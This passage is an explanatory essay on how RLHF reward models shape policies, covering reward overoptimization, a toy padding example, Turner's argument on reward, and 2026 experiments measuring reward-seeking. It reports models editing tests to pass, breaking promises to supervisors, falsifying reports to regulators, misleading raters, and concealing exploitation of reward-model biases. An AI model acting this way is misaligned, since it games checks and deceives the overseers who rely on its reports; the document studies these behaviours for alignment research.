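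*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) used similar small probes as reward models, some trained with labels and some without. The reward was therefore closer to a simple function of hidden states than it is in ordinary RLHF. Reinforcement learning failed with GPT-2 XL but worked with Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. It made Vicuna more accurate at QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, without lowering its performance on general language tasks. The training needed little data, and Macijauskas reports that truthfulness also improved beyond the target task.

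The result is encouraging evidence that the whole chain from hidden state to policy can work. But Macijauskas defines truthfulness as accuracy on question sets with known answers. A person checking those answers would rarely be fooled, so the experiment can't distinguish truth from human approval.

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF has taught policies to exploit raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that it has, for questions about long texts and for programming problems. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* criticizes the set-up of each experiment and describes a failed replication in the only setting tried. In the programming experiment, the reward came from running the two easiest tests for each problem rather than from a learned reward model.

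### When a policy pushes on the score

A head can read the right property well enough to rank ordinary answers and still fail once a policy trains against it. A small model shows how. Suppose a policy's answers vary in substance and padding, which are independent and both follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A little padding does almost no harm, while a lot does:

quality = substance − padding² / 4

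The reward model has learned to score responses on substance plus padding. It would rank about 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, a higher accuracy than most reward models reach on human labels.

When the policy trains on this score with a penalty for drifting from its starting probabilities, the best policy has the form π_ref · exp(r/β), which raises the average of both substance and padding by 1/β. Researchers often measure drift by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In this example, d is also 1/β, so the average score rises by 2d. Average quality changes by d − d²/4.

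| Drift d | Change in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +4 | +1 |
| 3 | +6 | +0.75 |
| 4 | +8 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | −1.25 |

The reward model is the same in every row. The score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls below its starting point. The extra padding barely lowers quality at first, but later it outweighs the gain in substance. For comparison, picking the best of about 150 answers produces a drift of 2.

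Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the first scaling study of the problem. They had a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for the raters. It labeled pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models and used the large one to check whether they had really improved. Its score followed

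d (a − b·d) when picking the best of n answers

d (a − b·log d) with reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. The example above has the first form, with a = 1 and b = ¼, although the match doesn't show that padding or anything like it caused the real curves. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a modest improvement in the ratio of a to b moves it much further out.

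In this experiment, the labels recorded exactly what the stand-in rater preferred, so the smaller models had no mistaken approval to learn. The answers still got worse after a point. Imperfect learning from a limited set of labels is therefore enough to cause overoptimization, even without the second problem, the gap between approval and goodness. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak quality of the answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so pretraining had not removed the need for labels.

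Millidge, though optimistic, accepts that a reward model may have exploitable weaknesses, especially if the policy trains without restraint and has much greater representational power than the reward model. Restraint helps, but perhaps less than hoped. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, penalizing drift worked much like stopping training early, and it did not improve the quality reached at a given amount of drift.

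Newer reward models still have this problem. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained a policy with a Skywork reward model, and the policy then did far worse on a cultural benchmark, probably for the same reason. Regularizing the reward model delays the problem. The third claim is therefore true only within some distance of the answers that the reward model learned from, and developers can't determine that distance from the model's ranking accuracy.

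### What reaches the policy

Suppose the reward model were perfect. The policy would still receive nothing from it except scores. In its simplest form, one step of reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights θ by

θ_new = θ + η A ∇ log π(y | x)

where A is the amount by which the answer's score exceeds the average for that prompt, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. The reward model's hidden states and head appear nowhere in the formula. If one reward model scores goodness and another scores approval, and they give the same number to every answer the policy writes during training, then the two training runs produce exactly the same policy, given the same random seed. So the concept behind the score can't pass to the policy. At most, the scores can lead the policy to settle on a similar concept of its own.

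Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever internal computations produced the rewarded action, and is not what a trained policy aims for. A policy trained this way may reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes up this point from Turner.

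Turner's argument weakens one pessimistic prediction, that a policy trained on reward will come to want reward, and equally weakens the optimistic prediction that it will come to want what the reward measures. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which the reward was correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The reward was for collecting the coin, but running right had earned every point, so training strengthened that behavior.

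In RLHF, a helpful answer could come from a tendency to help the user, from a habit of writing like the good assistants in the training text, or from a guess about what a grader would like. If all three lead to the same answer, they get the same score.

The optimists' best reply is that the policy is also a pretrained network, often from the same checkpoint as the reward model, and supervised fine-tuning has already taught it to write helpful answers. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen a representation of helpfulness that the policy already has and uses. The agent in the coin game had no earlier training that could have made "coin" a more natural target than "right". This reply makes the fourth claim plausible for ordinary requests. But it doesn't establish which of the policy's existing concepts training will strengthen, and a model pretrained on enough text about AI also has a concept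 of graders.

### Mistakes that reality corrects and mistakes that it doesn't

A further objection is that values lack the broad training pressure that capabilities have. Reasoning well lowers the loss on almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment tends to teach some of it. But if raters reward agreeableness over sincerity, the policy learns agreeableness, and nothing else in the training favors sincerity.

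The same difference continues after training. A model that has learned a bad rule for estimating logarithms will eventually detect the error, because its code fails or its results contradict each other, and it has a reason to fix the rule whatever its goals are. If a model has instead learned to be kind but also to make users depend on it, no wrong calculation reveals the problem. If it reviews its motives, it uses its current values to do so, and it may find nothing to fix.

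Pretraining answers part of this objection. A network's predictions of what people write about kindness are checked against the text, so its representation of kindness can improve with scale, like its knowledge of anything else. Millidge's claim that values come almost for free is about this representation, whereas the objection is about selecting which represented value a policy should act on. The text doesn't indicate which one to select, and if the labels select a slightly wrong one, a better representation only makes the policy pursue it more precisely. A policy that valued doing what its developers intend might correct itself, but training would first have to instill that value accurately.

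The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the system. The case for good generalization is strongest for the pretrained backbone, while the objection applies to the learned head and the policy's motives.

### Does reinforcement learning teach policies to please the grader?

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a policy acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is cheating for reward. A policy can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests as skipped, without any representation of a grader. And a reward-seeking policy can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

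That is why observation alone can't settle the matter. When the grader rewards what developers want, a policy that follows the grader and one that follows the developers act alike. The researchers therefore changed the policy's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers in a given style f, the measure is

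gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(users prefer f, grader prefers the opposite)

with logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the grader against someone else matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

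They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
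| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, although a model trained to please users sometimes seemed to side with the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. The average difference in the use of a Python style the grader preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b,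 at least, seems to have learned something broader than editing tests.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can point a policy at a concept. But the concept was the grader's judgment, so the policy is aimed at what the developers intended only while the grader's judgment matches it. This is consistent with Turner's argument, which is only that training on reward doesn't automatically produce such a policy.

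The evidence has serious limits. All the o3 checkpoints come from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, perhaps because it involved much less reinforcement learning than o3's, or the model may not have absorbed the content of the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

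Neither study tests a linear reward head. Both focus on reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and the invented documents for o3 described a code grader. A policy that has solved thousands of problems with hidden tests is likely to benefit from modeling the tests. A reward head trained on preference labels gives a smoother and vaguer signal, and being helpful may be easier for a policy to learn than modeling the head. Or the policy may learn the head's biases one at a time, without any general concept of a grader. Nobody has run the same experiment on checkpoints from ordinary RLHF.

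A policy can represent a reward model's biases and act on them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits reward models' biases and conceals that it does so. Researchers trained it to behave this way so that auditors could practice on it, so it is not evidence of how often the behavior arises without such training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying it to ordinary RLHF could help show whether training on a reward head favors attention to the grader.

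### Where the label ends and the concept begins

Suppose a rater prefers an answer that opens by admitting an earlier mistake. The label records only that preference. Its effect depends on how the backbone's hidden states for the two answers differ, and they might differ in honesty, apology, length or all three. Labels are evidence from outside the network about which of the backbone's features to reward.

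A team from the company Goodfire, quoted by the research institute Ai2, compares a preference dataset to a program that nobody can simply read and debug. In this comparison, the backbone is like a compiler, because the same labels can produce different rewards in a different network, just as the same source code can behave differently under a different compiler.

With a frozen backbone, the labels set the weights of the head, and pretraining (with any later tuning) fixes the features those weights apply to. More labels can improve the weights but can't add features.

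Full fine-tuning makes it hard to separate what came from the labels from what came from pretraining. Each label changes the backbone along directions that pretraining made available, so the next label acts on a slightly different backbone. After tens of thousands of labels, the features may be nearly the original ones with new weights, or the labels may have merged some, split others and added a few. At that point, there is no single answer to how much of the reward came from the labels, because they were changing the features as well as selecting among them. One can still ask what would have happened with other labels or another backbone, and the answer can differ between properties. The penalty on web addresses in Riggs's reward model would probably disappear with different labels, while a preference for "love" over "freedom" might persist across many different sets of labels.

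"The model's own concepts" could mean those of the reward model or those of the policy, since the two are different networks by the end of training even if they began as copies. RLHF selects features in the reward model directly, through the labels, but it affects the policy's concepts only through scores on the answers that the policy happens to write.
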